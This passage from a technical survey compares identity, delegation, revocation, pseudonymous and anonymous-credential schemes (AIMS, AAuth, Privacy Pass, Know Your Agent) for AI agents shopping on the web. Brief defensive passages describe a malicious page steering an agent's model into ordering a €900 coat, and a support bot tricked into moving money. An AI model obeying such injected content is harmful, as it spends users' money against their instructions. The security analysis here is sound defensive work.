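The coat shop would still struggle to use such a proof, because it needs the public keys of the companies involved in advance and has none on first contact. The proof also reveals much of the delegation graph, which AAuth is designed to hide from shops. Liu and colleagues do not specify how a platform learns of a revocation, so VERA determines which agents should lose access but not how soon they lose it.

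#### When another path should not save an agent

The rule works better for withdrawing a task than for stopping a hijacked agent. If an attacker takes over the payment agent, Ana wants it stopped even though her travel agent still authorises it. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking the whole agent is appropriate when someone has stolen its key.

The rule also treats the paths as alternatives. If a company requires two managers to authorise a payment agent, the agent should lose access as soon as either manager withdraws. Systems that require joint approval need a different formula.

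Limits on what an agent may buy add another complication. Suppose the shopping agent allowed the payment agent to spend €150 on a coat, and the travel agent allowed it to spend €400 on train tickets. After the shopping agent withdraws, the payment agent should still be able to buy tickets but not coats. VERA's signed records attach a permission to each delegation, so a system could draw a separate graph for each permission. But if the limits themselves differ from path to path, the system must know which paths survive, not just that one does. Liu and colleagues don't cover that case.

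### One customer behind a shared agent

Ben may have a perfectly ordinary agent with an unrevoked credential. The shop objects to Ben, whom it can't see.

Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) addresses this problem for agents that run on an operator's computers. It starts from the Intermediation Principle, Cloudflare's term for the idea that putting an agent between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or anyone's security responsibilities.

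As Rijo reports, the shop should therefore be able to recognise Ben, serve him and hold him accountable, as it could if he visited in person. Cloudflare wants the agent and its operator to be accountable too, "because an Agent can do what no User could". For example, an agent never gets tired and can do many things at once.

Sites have long been able to block a proxy or VPN and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, but Rijo notes that the paper doesn't give agents' current share of traffic or a date for the change. Amazon and several banks currently block entire agents, so the argument is stronger for a small shop that can't afford to lose the customers.

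The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members. The coalition will need the operators, because only they can pass on information about a customer who has no account at the site.

#### The Hashed User ID

Customers who do have an account are easier to single out, and Cloudflare already has a tool for this. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, calls it the Hashed User ID. It works as follows:

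1. Ben's agent logs in to the shop with his username. The request passes through Cloudflare, which filters the shop's traffic.
2. Cloudflare turns the username into a scrambled identifier. The identifier stays the same each time Ben logs in to this shop, but differs from his identifier at any other domain. Cloudflare does not log or store the username for this purpose.
3. The shop looks up what that identifier has been doing, such as how often it logs in and from which countries.
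4. The shop writes a rule that blocks the identifier. Ana's agent still gets in, even though it has the same operator and perhaps the same network address.

In October Cloudflare added a dashboard for such investigations. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) presents it as a response to fraudsters who use AI to get past checks that evaluate each request in isolation.

The shop can use the Hashed User ID without the operator's help. But according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the identifier comes from the credentials users give the site, so an agent that searches the catalogue 10,000 times without logging in doesn't have one. The feature is also available only to enterprise customers with early access, who must switch it on.

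A rule based only on the identifier would also block Ben when he visits in person. The shop could avoid this by applying the rule only to requests that carry the operator's signature. The approach has a more basic problem for banks, because it relies on the agent logging in as the customer, which JPMorgan and Schwab refuse to allow.

Ben could open a second account. Lee argues that creating one believable account after another is much more work for an attacker than changing network addresses, which takes almost no effort.

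#### A different pseudonym for each site

For visitors without an account, the operator could supply the handle. Google asked for such a feature in Web Bot Auth in 2025. The operator could send Ben's customer number, but every site would then receive the same number, and the sites could use it to combine their records about him. A pairwise pseudonym prevents this because it stays the same whenever a user visits one platform but is different at every other platform.

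The operator can compute it with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons also use. It keeps a secret key k and calculates

p = HMAC(k, user | site),

where the vertical bar separates the two parts. With invented values on the right, three pseudonyms might be:

```
HMAC(k, "ana-1138 | shop.example")  = 7c1e...
HMAC(k, "ana-1138 | books.example") = b240...
HMAC(k, "ben-2207 | shop.example")  = 19fa...
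```

The operator includes p in the signed part of each request. When Ben's agent tries its third stolen card, the shop blocks 19fa... but not 7c1e.... The shop doesn't learn Ben's name. If the coat shop and the bookshop compare their records, they can't tell from the pseudonyms that 7c1e... and b240... are both Ana.

The operator needs the key k because a shop that doesn't know k can't check a leaked list of email addresses for a match. If the operator used an ordinary hash of an email address and the site's name, the shop could hash every address on the list and compare the results. At ten million hashes a second, checking a billion addresses would take 100 seconds.

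The shop can also report 19fa... to the operator. The operator recomputes the pseudonym for each of its 10,000 customers until it finds Ben, which takes a fraction of a second, and can then close his account. Closing it cuts off Ben's agent at every site, without any of them learning who he is. If the operator ignores such reports, the shop has a better reason to block the operator entirely.

The arrangement depends on an honest operator. The operator could give Ben a new pseudonym after each ban, and the shop would take him for a new customer. If the operator replaces k, every pseudonym changes and all the bans lapse, unless the operator has stored the old pseudonyms. Ben could also get a new pseudonym by opening another account, if the operator's checks on new customers don't catch him.

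The pseudonym does not hide the user or the site from the operator, which needs to know both to calculate p. If the operator also hosts the agent's browser, it can see which products Ana looked at and what she bought. AAuth partly separates these roles, because the person server issues the pseudonym and the operator may be another company. But the person server still learns which shops ask for access to Ana's account or her authority.

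### The privacy objection

Identifiers that let a platform ban one user can also let it track others. Flanagan worries that these identifiers, and the information that parties exchange to establish trust, will let services connect a person's activity in one place with their activity elsewhere. Websites already track people, but an agent may also disclose why it is acting.

Her example is a traveller who uses an agent to look for a flight. From ordinary tracking, an airline might learn that someone visited several airline websites. If the agent passed on its instructions, the airline could learn that the traveller has a certain medical condition, can't pay more than a certain price, and is going to a job interview that their current employer must not find out about. Nobody involved in the booking needs all of this. Someone who uses an agent because of a disability could reveal the disability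 in the same way.

Even a limit that seems harmless can reveal private information. If Ana's agent tells the shop that she will pay up to €150, the shop has a reason to show her coats priced at €149. Her bank could enforce the limit instead, so the shop would learn only whether the payment went through.

A pairwise pseudonym, which Hardt calls a directed identifier, addresses only part of this objection. It stops the agent's credential from becoming a new way to link Ana's visits, but the coat shop and the bookshop can still link them by her delivery address and perhaps her card number. If her agent shows both shops the same mission hash, they can also match that without knowing what the mission says. A protocol that gives each shop a different pseudonym also needs to vary every other value that would otherwise stay the same for one person.

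The objection is stronger for browsing than for buying. When Ana buys a coat, she has to give the shop an address anyway, and the shop may need to know who she is to settle a dispute. When her agent is only comparing prices, the shop needs some protection against excessive requests, but it doesn't need a record of everything she has looked at over the past year.

### Limiting requests without recognising the user

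Anonymous credentials offer that kind of protection. An issuer checks something about a user, who can later prove to a site that the check took place without the site or the issuer recognising them. Cloudflare has accepted one version, Privacy Pass, since 2019. In its April 2026 essay, Cloudflare reports billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day on its network, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses.

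One way to make such a token is a blind signature. In simplified form, with an issuer whose public key is (N, e) and whose private key is d, it works like this:

1. Ana's agent chooses a random token m and computes its hash h. It also chooses a random number r and sends the issuer b = h × r^e mod N.
2. The issuer checks whatever it requires, such as a solved puzzle, and returns b^d, which equals h^d × r mod N.
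3. The agent divides by r and is left with s = h^d mod N, a valid signature on h.
4. The agent gives m and s to the shop. The shop confirms that s^e = h mod N and that nobody has used m before.

The issuer saw only b. Because r is random, b could belong to any token, so the issuer can't recognise m later, even if the shop hands over all its records.

These tokens are hard to revoke. Cloudflare notes that if an issuer gives a client 100 tokens and the client begins to misuse them after the first few visits, nobody can invalidate the rest. Each token also works only once, so an agent that visits many pages needs a large supply.

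Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), an agent obtains one credential containing a secret x and can use it a fixed number of times at each site. For the i-th request, it sends a tag computed from x, the site and i, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine and that i is no higher than the limit. If the limit at a shop is 100, the agent can produce 100 different tags that the shop can't link to one another. A 101st request would have to reuse a number, and the shop would recognize the repeated tag. The shop can therefore cap an abusive agent's requests, but it can't cut the agent off after request 20, because it can't link that request to the next one.

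Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) come closer to a ban. The agent holds a token with a hidden balance. To make a request, it spends some credit and proves that the balance is large enough. The shop then returns a new token for the remainder, which it can't link to the old one. If the request is abusive, the shop can withhold the new token, and the agent loses its remaining credit.

This works only if the shop notices the abuse straight away. If Ben pays with a stolen card and the card's owner complains three weeks later, the shop can't tell which anonymous token Ben holds by then. Ben may also hold several credentials, unless the issuer limits how many one person can get. So for purchases, the shop still needs an account or a pseudonym.

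Cloudflare acknowledges that even when tokens are anonymous, sites may still link visits by network address, cookies, account or timing. If Ana's agent sends a request every ten seconds from the same address, the shop can guess that the requests come from the same agent. The shop learns less from the address when thousands of people use the same cloud-hosted agent, but the agent's operator then sees all their visits.

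#### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare claims that a system for limiting requests can have only two of three properties. It can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable:

- A decentralised and anonymous system has no accountability, since a blocked client can return under a new identity at no cost. Cloudflare considers this the web's default.
- A decentralised and accountable system requires people to identify themselves. Cloudflare's example is "Log in with", where the user needs an account and reveals their activity to a third party.
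- An anonymous and accountable system probably needs common rules and someone to enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that offers both properties to the same party.

Pairwise pseudonyms fit the third description. Ben is anonymous to the shop and can still lose his access, but only because the operator knows who he is and enforces the ban.

Cloudflare bases this trilemma on observation of existing systems and doesn't prove it. It considers decentralisation mandatory on the open web but also wants anonymity and accountability, and it admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve all three. It plans to have many competing issuers, with each site choosing which to trust. This would reduce the conflict, but sites would have to find out which issuers are careless. Privacy Pass gives sites no way to report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens, which also makes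 it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing anything if they can't limit anonymous visitors. Anonymous credentials could prevent that, but they could also become a new barrier. A site that now accepts proof of a solved puzzle could later require proof of a recent device or a Google account. Cloudflare's proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device or browser and use the web with it.

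This matters most for people who run their own agents. If Ana ran OpenClaw on an old laptop and some issuer accepted that laptop, an anonymous token would spare her from publishing a key under her own name. The planned PACT tokens might suit her, but Search Engine Journal reported in June 2026 that nobody had announced when they would be available.

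## New protocols, existing ones combined, or limits on the action

Engineers disagree about how much has to change before a shop can safely serve agents like Ana's. Some say the necessary standards already exist and only need combining. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need a new protocol. Others would first limit what any visitor can do at the checkout, because many agents will never present a credential.

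### AIMS: combining what exists

AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, is a conceptual model, not a product or a new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues arrange existing standards in layers, each of which relies on the ones below it. From the bottom up, they are:

| Layer | What it does | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | WIMSE identifiers, including SPIFFE names |
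| Credentials | Tie the name to a key for a short time | WIMSE and SPIFFE certificates and tokens |
| Provisioning | Checks the agent and its machine, then issues and renews credentials | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Proves the agent's identity to a platform | Mutual TLS, HTTP Message Signatures, WIMSE proof tokens |
| Authorisation | Decides what the agent may do | OAuth |
| Monitoring and remediation | Logs what happened and reacts to warnings | The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework |

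Policy and compliance run alongside all six layers, and AIMS leaves each organisation to choose its own tools for them.

The top layer could speed up revocation. If Ana's operator discovers that someone has hijacked her agent, it can warn every party that subscribes to such notices. Recipients must then stop relying on any saved token or decision that the warning invalidates. But subscribing is optional, so some shops would miss the warning.

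AIMS also covers what happens after the shop accepts a request. Ana's order may go through separate programs for stock, payment and delivery. If they all pass along her agent's access token, a thief who finds it in a log can place a different order. The shop can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and can include the amount. A thief can't raise that amount or reuse the transaction token for another purchase.

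#### The argument that agents are workloads

Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" and no shortage of standards. Lombardo works at AWS and helped write the AIMS draft. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent is a workload, meaning a running program. It calls a language model and outside tools in a loop until the task is finished.
2. Standards for naming workloads, checking their identity and giving them limited access are mature and widely used.
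3. Agents are riskier than other workloads but need the same things.
4. Where a standard doesn't fit, a narrow extension will fix it.

It follows that engineers should combine and extend existing standards instead of starting again.

One objection to the first premise is that a language model, not a programmer, decides what an agent does next. AIMS addresses this by treating the program as the workload and the model as an outside service that the program calls. The model may suggest a purchase, but it must never have access to the agent's credentials or to any others that the tools require. An agent that types Ana's password into a login page breaks this rule if its model can read the password. Under the rule, a malicious page can't get the model to reveal a key, but it can still get the model to choose the €900 coat, and the program will then sign the order like any other.

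Hardt disputes the second premise, arguing that SPIFFE and WIMSE operate within a single company's trust domain and don't help an agent that deals with other organisations. To work across domains, AIMS uses OAuth. Ana's agent would exchange its current token for a signed grant and present that to the shop's authorisation server, which would issue a token for the shop. But the shop's server must already trust whoever signed the grant. One version spares the user a second login by relying on an identity provider that all the servers trust. Kasselman and colleagues note that companies typically use this version internally, to connect their staff to several online services.

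*Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, adapts AIMS to operators that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an opaque identifier that the operator never reassigns, and a separate issuer for each customer signs the agent's grant. The receiving server establishes trust once, using the issuer's published keys, and doesn't have to register every agent. The shop still has to decide which issuers to trust.

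Lombardo supports the second premise by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in with short-lived workload credentials instead of fixed API keys. This is good evidence for programs that call a service where their owner already has an account, but weaker evidence for an agent visiting a shop that has no prior relationship with its operator.

The third premise is weaker. Lombardo lists four ways in which agents differ from other workloads: they choose their tools as they run, they cross trust domains, many exist for only seconds, and one with poorly restricted credentials resembles a privileged insider who leaves no audit trail. Shorter-lived credentials and better logs can reduce the last two problems. The first difference adds a step as well as a risk, because somebody must turn Ana's sentence into permissions before OAuth can grant them. AIMS assigns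 this to the agent's planning step, where "at most €150" can become a general permission to order, and leaves the method out of scope.

Kasselman and colleagues themselves identify a gap that tests the fourth premise. Suppose the shop finds, halfway through the checkout, that the order needs Ana's approval. A confirmation in the agent's own app isn't enough under AIMS, because an authorisation server has to issue the permission. An existing protocol called CIBA can send Ana a request on her phone, but the client has to start it, and here it is the shop that needs the approval. Lombardo describes a new draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, that reverses the order:

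1. The shop signs a challenge describing the operation that needs approval.
2. The agent passes the challenge to a client application, which presents it to an authorisation server.
3. The server obtains the approval and issues an access token for that transaction only.

Three further drafts add agent details to transaction tokens, let those tokens support access across domains, and define security warnings about workloads. This is more new work than the word "assembly" suggests, but each draft builds on standards that companies already use, so the fourth premise looks plausible for these gaps.

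### AAuth: starting again

Hardt thinks the mismatch is too deep to repair this way. His case for AAuth comes down to these premises:

1. Conventional software knows which services it will call before it runs. Agents discover services as they go, and may need a decision long after the user started the task.
2. A client that meets strangers needs an identity that any of them can verify, whereas an OAuth client has only the IDs that individual servers have given it.
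3. The user needs someone to represent her when an agent asks for access, but OAuth's authorisation server belongs to the platform's side.
4. Adding these things to OAuth would break compatibility and produce something unrecognisable.

He concludes that agents need their own protocol.

The first premise doesn't hold for every agent. A shop's refund agent, for example, may use the same order database every day. Hardt accepts that existing tools suit some settings, and recommends mutual TLS for a company's internal infrastructure. His argument is therefore mainly about agents that work across organisations.

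OAuth's recent changes weaken the second premise. Hardt's main example is MCP's automatic registration, which gave an agent a different client ID at every server. His September draft still criticises this, although MCP's July revision had already deprecated it in favour of using URLs as client IDs, which can stay the same at every server. Hardt could reply that a URL usually identifies a program and not a running copy of it, but McGuinness's proposal would add an identifier for the copy to OAuth.

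Hardt also objects that OAuth's tokens work for whoever holds them. The DPoP extension already ties an OAuth token to a key, and Hardt recommends it for existing OAuth systems. He still objects that an agent using DPoP must first get a token, whereas an AAuth agent can identify itself in its first request to a shop. Web Bot Auth also allows this, although its signature may identify only the operator.

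The third premise is the strongest part of Hardt's case. If Ana's agent compares coats at 20 shops and each requires its own OAuth login and consent, Ana has to deal with 20 authorisation servers. With AAuth, her agent deals with one person server, which she chooses and which has the details of the whole task. He argues that combining this server with the platform's policy server would confuse the interests of the person asking for access with those of the party granting it.

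AAuth requires the shop to trust a person server chosen by its customer, and any person server can vouch for a user at any shop without prior setup. A fraudster could exploit this by running a person server and reporting that an invented customer had consented. To guard against this, the shop would have to vet person servers as it now vets operators, or send important requests to its own access server.

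Hardt supports the fourth premise partly with the resource token, in which the platform signs a description of the access an agent needs. He notes that platforms in OAuth only check tokens and never sign such descriptions, so he considers this a change to the architecture. Yet the *Transaction Authorization Challenge* draft extends OAuth with a message that the platform signs. The draft doesn't reproduce AAuth's person server or missions, but it shows that at least one of Hardt's main features doesn't require a new protocol.

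#### Why not mutual TLS or GNAP

Mutual TLS checks a connection, but a shop may want different evidence for browsing than for buying. Hardt therefore proposes signing each request. He also objects that mutual TLS needs certificate authorities and fails behind traffic filters.

GNAP, the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol, is a closer rival. It already requires proof of possession by default and lets clients identify themselves without advance registration. Hardt gives four reasons for not extending it:

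- A GNAP platform checks tokens but doesn't sign a description of the request.
- GNAP can't pass a request for consent back through a chain of services. If a travel site calls an airline and the airline needs the traveller's approval, the request has no route back to her.
- A GNAP client must deal directly with each access server, whereas an AAuth agent deals only with its person server.
- GNAP leaves so many choices open that developers would have to make dozens of decisions before their systems could work together.

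The last reason supports a stricter version of GNAP as much as it supports a new protocol. Hardt replies that a version with all the necessary restrictions would have little in common with other GNAP systems. That is plausible given the first three reasons, but a new protocol starts with no users. He answers that adoption can be gradual, since a shop can begin by checking agents' signatures and add the other parts later.

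#### The other AAuth

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) has the same name but is a very different proposal, which extends OAuth. Its agent answers a business's customer support line. A caller on an ordinary phone line can't go through OAuth's login and consent pages. Businesses have traditionally given such bots a powerful service account with access to every customer's data. A language model with that access might fill the wrong patient's prescription or transfer money for a caller who tricks it.

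Rosenberg and White replace the service account with a token for one customer:

1. The agent asks for personal details, such as the caller's name, date of birth and the last four digits of a US social security number.
2. It sends them to the business's authorisation server.
3. The server looks for a customer who matches all of them.
4. If it finds one, it issues a token limited to that customer. Otherwise it refuses.

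The design assumes that most combinations of details match no customer. In their example, the model changes John Smith's birthday from 3 April to 4 March, and the server finds no match. Suppose a business with a million customers checked only the four digits and the birthday. With 10,000 possible endings and about 25,600 birthdays over 70 years, there are about 256 million combinations. If the details were spread evenly, a random wrong combination would match a customer about 0.4% of the time. Checking the name as well would make false matches much rarer.

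This protects against the model's mistakes better than against fraud. A caller who has bought someone's details from a data breach can give the right answers, just as they could to a human employee. For more sensitive actions, a staff member must approve the request through the authorisation server. The draft, which expired in April 2026, was unfinished. Its description of the new token endpoint reads "Details to be filled in".

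The two proposals don't settle whether OAuth can serve agents in general, because they address different problems. In Rosenberg and White's main case, the business runs the agent and already has records about its customers, so an extension may well be enough. When Ana's agent visits a new shop, the shop doesn't run the agent and has no records about her.

### Know Your Agent: limits that apply to everyone

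Both versions of AAuth, like AIMS, need the agent's cooperation. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) considers what to do when an agent doesn't identify itself. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses.

In his approach, if an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service checks that evidence and keeps a record. Before anything consequential, the service also limits the action itself. It might cap spending, ask the person for fresh confirmation, send a receipt or provide a way to undo the result.

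The argument for the second part runs as follows:

1. Some agents present no credential, and a service can't reliably tell them from its customers.
2. Checks on credentials restrict only the agents that present them.
3. A service can limit consequential actions on its own systems, whoever requests them.

Services should therefore limit those actions even if they also check credentials. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise holds that an identity layer can show a website who a visitor is but not whether to let them in.

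A possible objection to the first premise is that bot detectors look for signs of automation, such as unusual mouse movements or timing. Loosemore accepts that they sometimes work, but even a correct detection doesn't show whether the customer asked the software to act. A detector may flag both a fraudster's script and an assistant that Ana uses because she can't operate a mouse.

A service might avoid the second premise by refusing all unsigned requests. Loosemore's diagram includes this rule: "No signature, no entry." The rule can work for a channel reserved for agents, but applying it to the whole website would shut out ordinary people, whose browsers don't sign requests. If the service accepts unsigned requests so that people can use the site, agents can send unsigned requests too.

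The third premise holds for a price, which the shop can always see, but the limit is hard to choose. If Ana hasn't told the shop about her €150 budget, the shop might ask for confirmation only above €500. That would catch the €900 coat but not one for €300. A lower threshold would catch more mistakes but interrupt more honest customers. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and 2% cost more than €500, it has to send 200 confirmation requests a day. If 30% cost more than €150, a €150 threshold would require 3,000.

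Some actions are also harder to undo than others. Ana can return a coat, but she can't make a recipient forget her medical history. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted payments and records can work together. He doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints, where no single number measures the damage.

Limits on individual actions also don't solve the problem of too many legitimate ones. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Each objection might be authorised and reasonable, but the office still has to answer them all. This case involves people using AI rather than independent agents moving through services. Loosemore says that Know Your Agent won't deal with all of this pressure.

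His evidence for a rapid shift to agents is limited too. Visits to US shops from links in AI services were 4,700% higher in July 2025 than a year earlier, but from a tiny base. Most came from people researching products, and they were less likely than other visitors to buy. The case for action limits doesn't depend on fast growth, because they also protect customers against stolen passwords and their own mistakes.

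### How the three answers handle four kinds of agent

The approaches work best in different places:

| Kind of agent | AIMS | Hardt's AAuth | Limits on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's internal agent | Works well, because the company controls the machines and permissions | Adds little for fixed internal services | Can cap the damage if someone hijacks the agent |
| A cloud-hosted personal agent | Works once the platform trusts the operator's issuer | Works on first contact if both sides support it | Work, but the platform may not know the user's own limit |
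| A short-lived subagent | Can issue its credential automatically | Gives it a name and key, with authority obtained through its parent | Work if the platform counts all the subagents' actions together |
| An agent in the user's browser or on their device | Works mainly on devices that a company manages | Works if the agent has a provider and chooses to identify itself | Work even if the agent presents nothing |

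AIMS is the natural choice for the shop's refund agent. A cap of €200 per refund would still be useful, since a misled agent can send a valid request for €2,000.

AIMS and AAuth compete most directly for Ana's cloud-hosted agent. Large operators and large shops can probably agree on which issuers to trust, so AIMS may be enough for them. AAuth is more useful to a small shop that deals with many operators for the first time, if the shop can judge their person servers. The choice is the same for the checkout subagent, but there is less time to make it.

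#### The agent that looks like Ana

An agent inside Ana's own browser is the hardest case. Suppose she logs in to the coat shop in the morning and leaves OpenClaw running on her laptop, and the agent clicks through the checkout that afternoon. The shop may see the same cookies, account, device and home address as when Ana was clicking. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

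AIMS could help if Ana's employer managed the laptop, because the employer could check the device and issue a credential, but no company does this for her own laptop. AAuth would let a provider name her agent, but nothing forces the agent to present that name. An agent that does present it risks being blocked, as Amazon blocks assistants that it recognises. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves has to offer something in return, such as fewer interruptions or a higher spending limit.

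If an agent doesn't identify itself, the shop has to rely on limiting what it can do. The shop could ask Ana to confirm an unusual order, but an emailed link is useless if the agent can read her email. A passkey is better. It is a login key stored on a device, and Ana can unlock it with her fingerprint or face. Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys for logging in because they resist phishing. For an order, the request should also show the coat and the price on a device the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, Ana might approve €900 while believing she has approved €150.

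The shop could then send a receipt to Ana's phone and wait an hour before shipping. If the agent has bought the wrong coat for €149, a price limit won't prevent the mistake, but Ana can still cancel if she reads the receipt in time. A bank would need stricter rules, because a thief can move money elsewhere within minutes.

### Where standardisation stands

AIMS has made the most progress toward becoming a standard. The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the draft and, by September 2026, had replaced it with a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group will now develop it together, but it isn't a finished standard. Hardt's AAuth remains an individual draft without a working group's backing, and its September version expires on 29 March 2027. Carleton's adaptation of AIMS is also an individual draft.

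Lombardo complains that new proposals for agent identity keep reinventing basic concepts. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication than one might expect among the established groups. For example, the IETF's AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it doesn't enforce those preferences or authenticate crawlers, which Web Bot Auth does. Lombardo and Flanagan can both be right, because anyone can submit an individual draft, whereas a working group has an agreed charter.

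It's not yet as clear where auditing will be standardized. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind requested an IETF session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The aim is to record who delegated a task to an agent and what the agent then did. The request lists a common data model for these records as a possible product. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco.

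The session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to discuss whether a topic is ready for a working group. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. The speakers on use cases included Jonathan Rosenberg, who co-wrote the OAuth-based AAuth, and Nick Steele, a co-author of AIMS.

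A shared record could help settle the dispute over Ana's €900 coat, since the shop, the operator and the bank each see only part of what happened. It would have to link their records without giving all three her full instructions. The agenda listed privacy and the difference between logging and auditing as topics for the opening talk.
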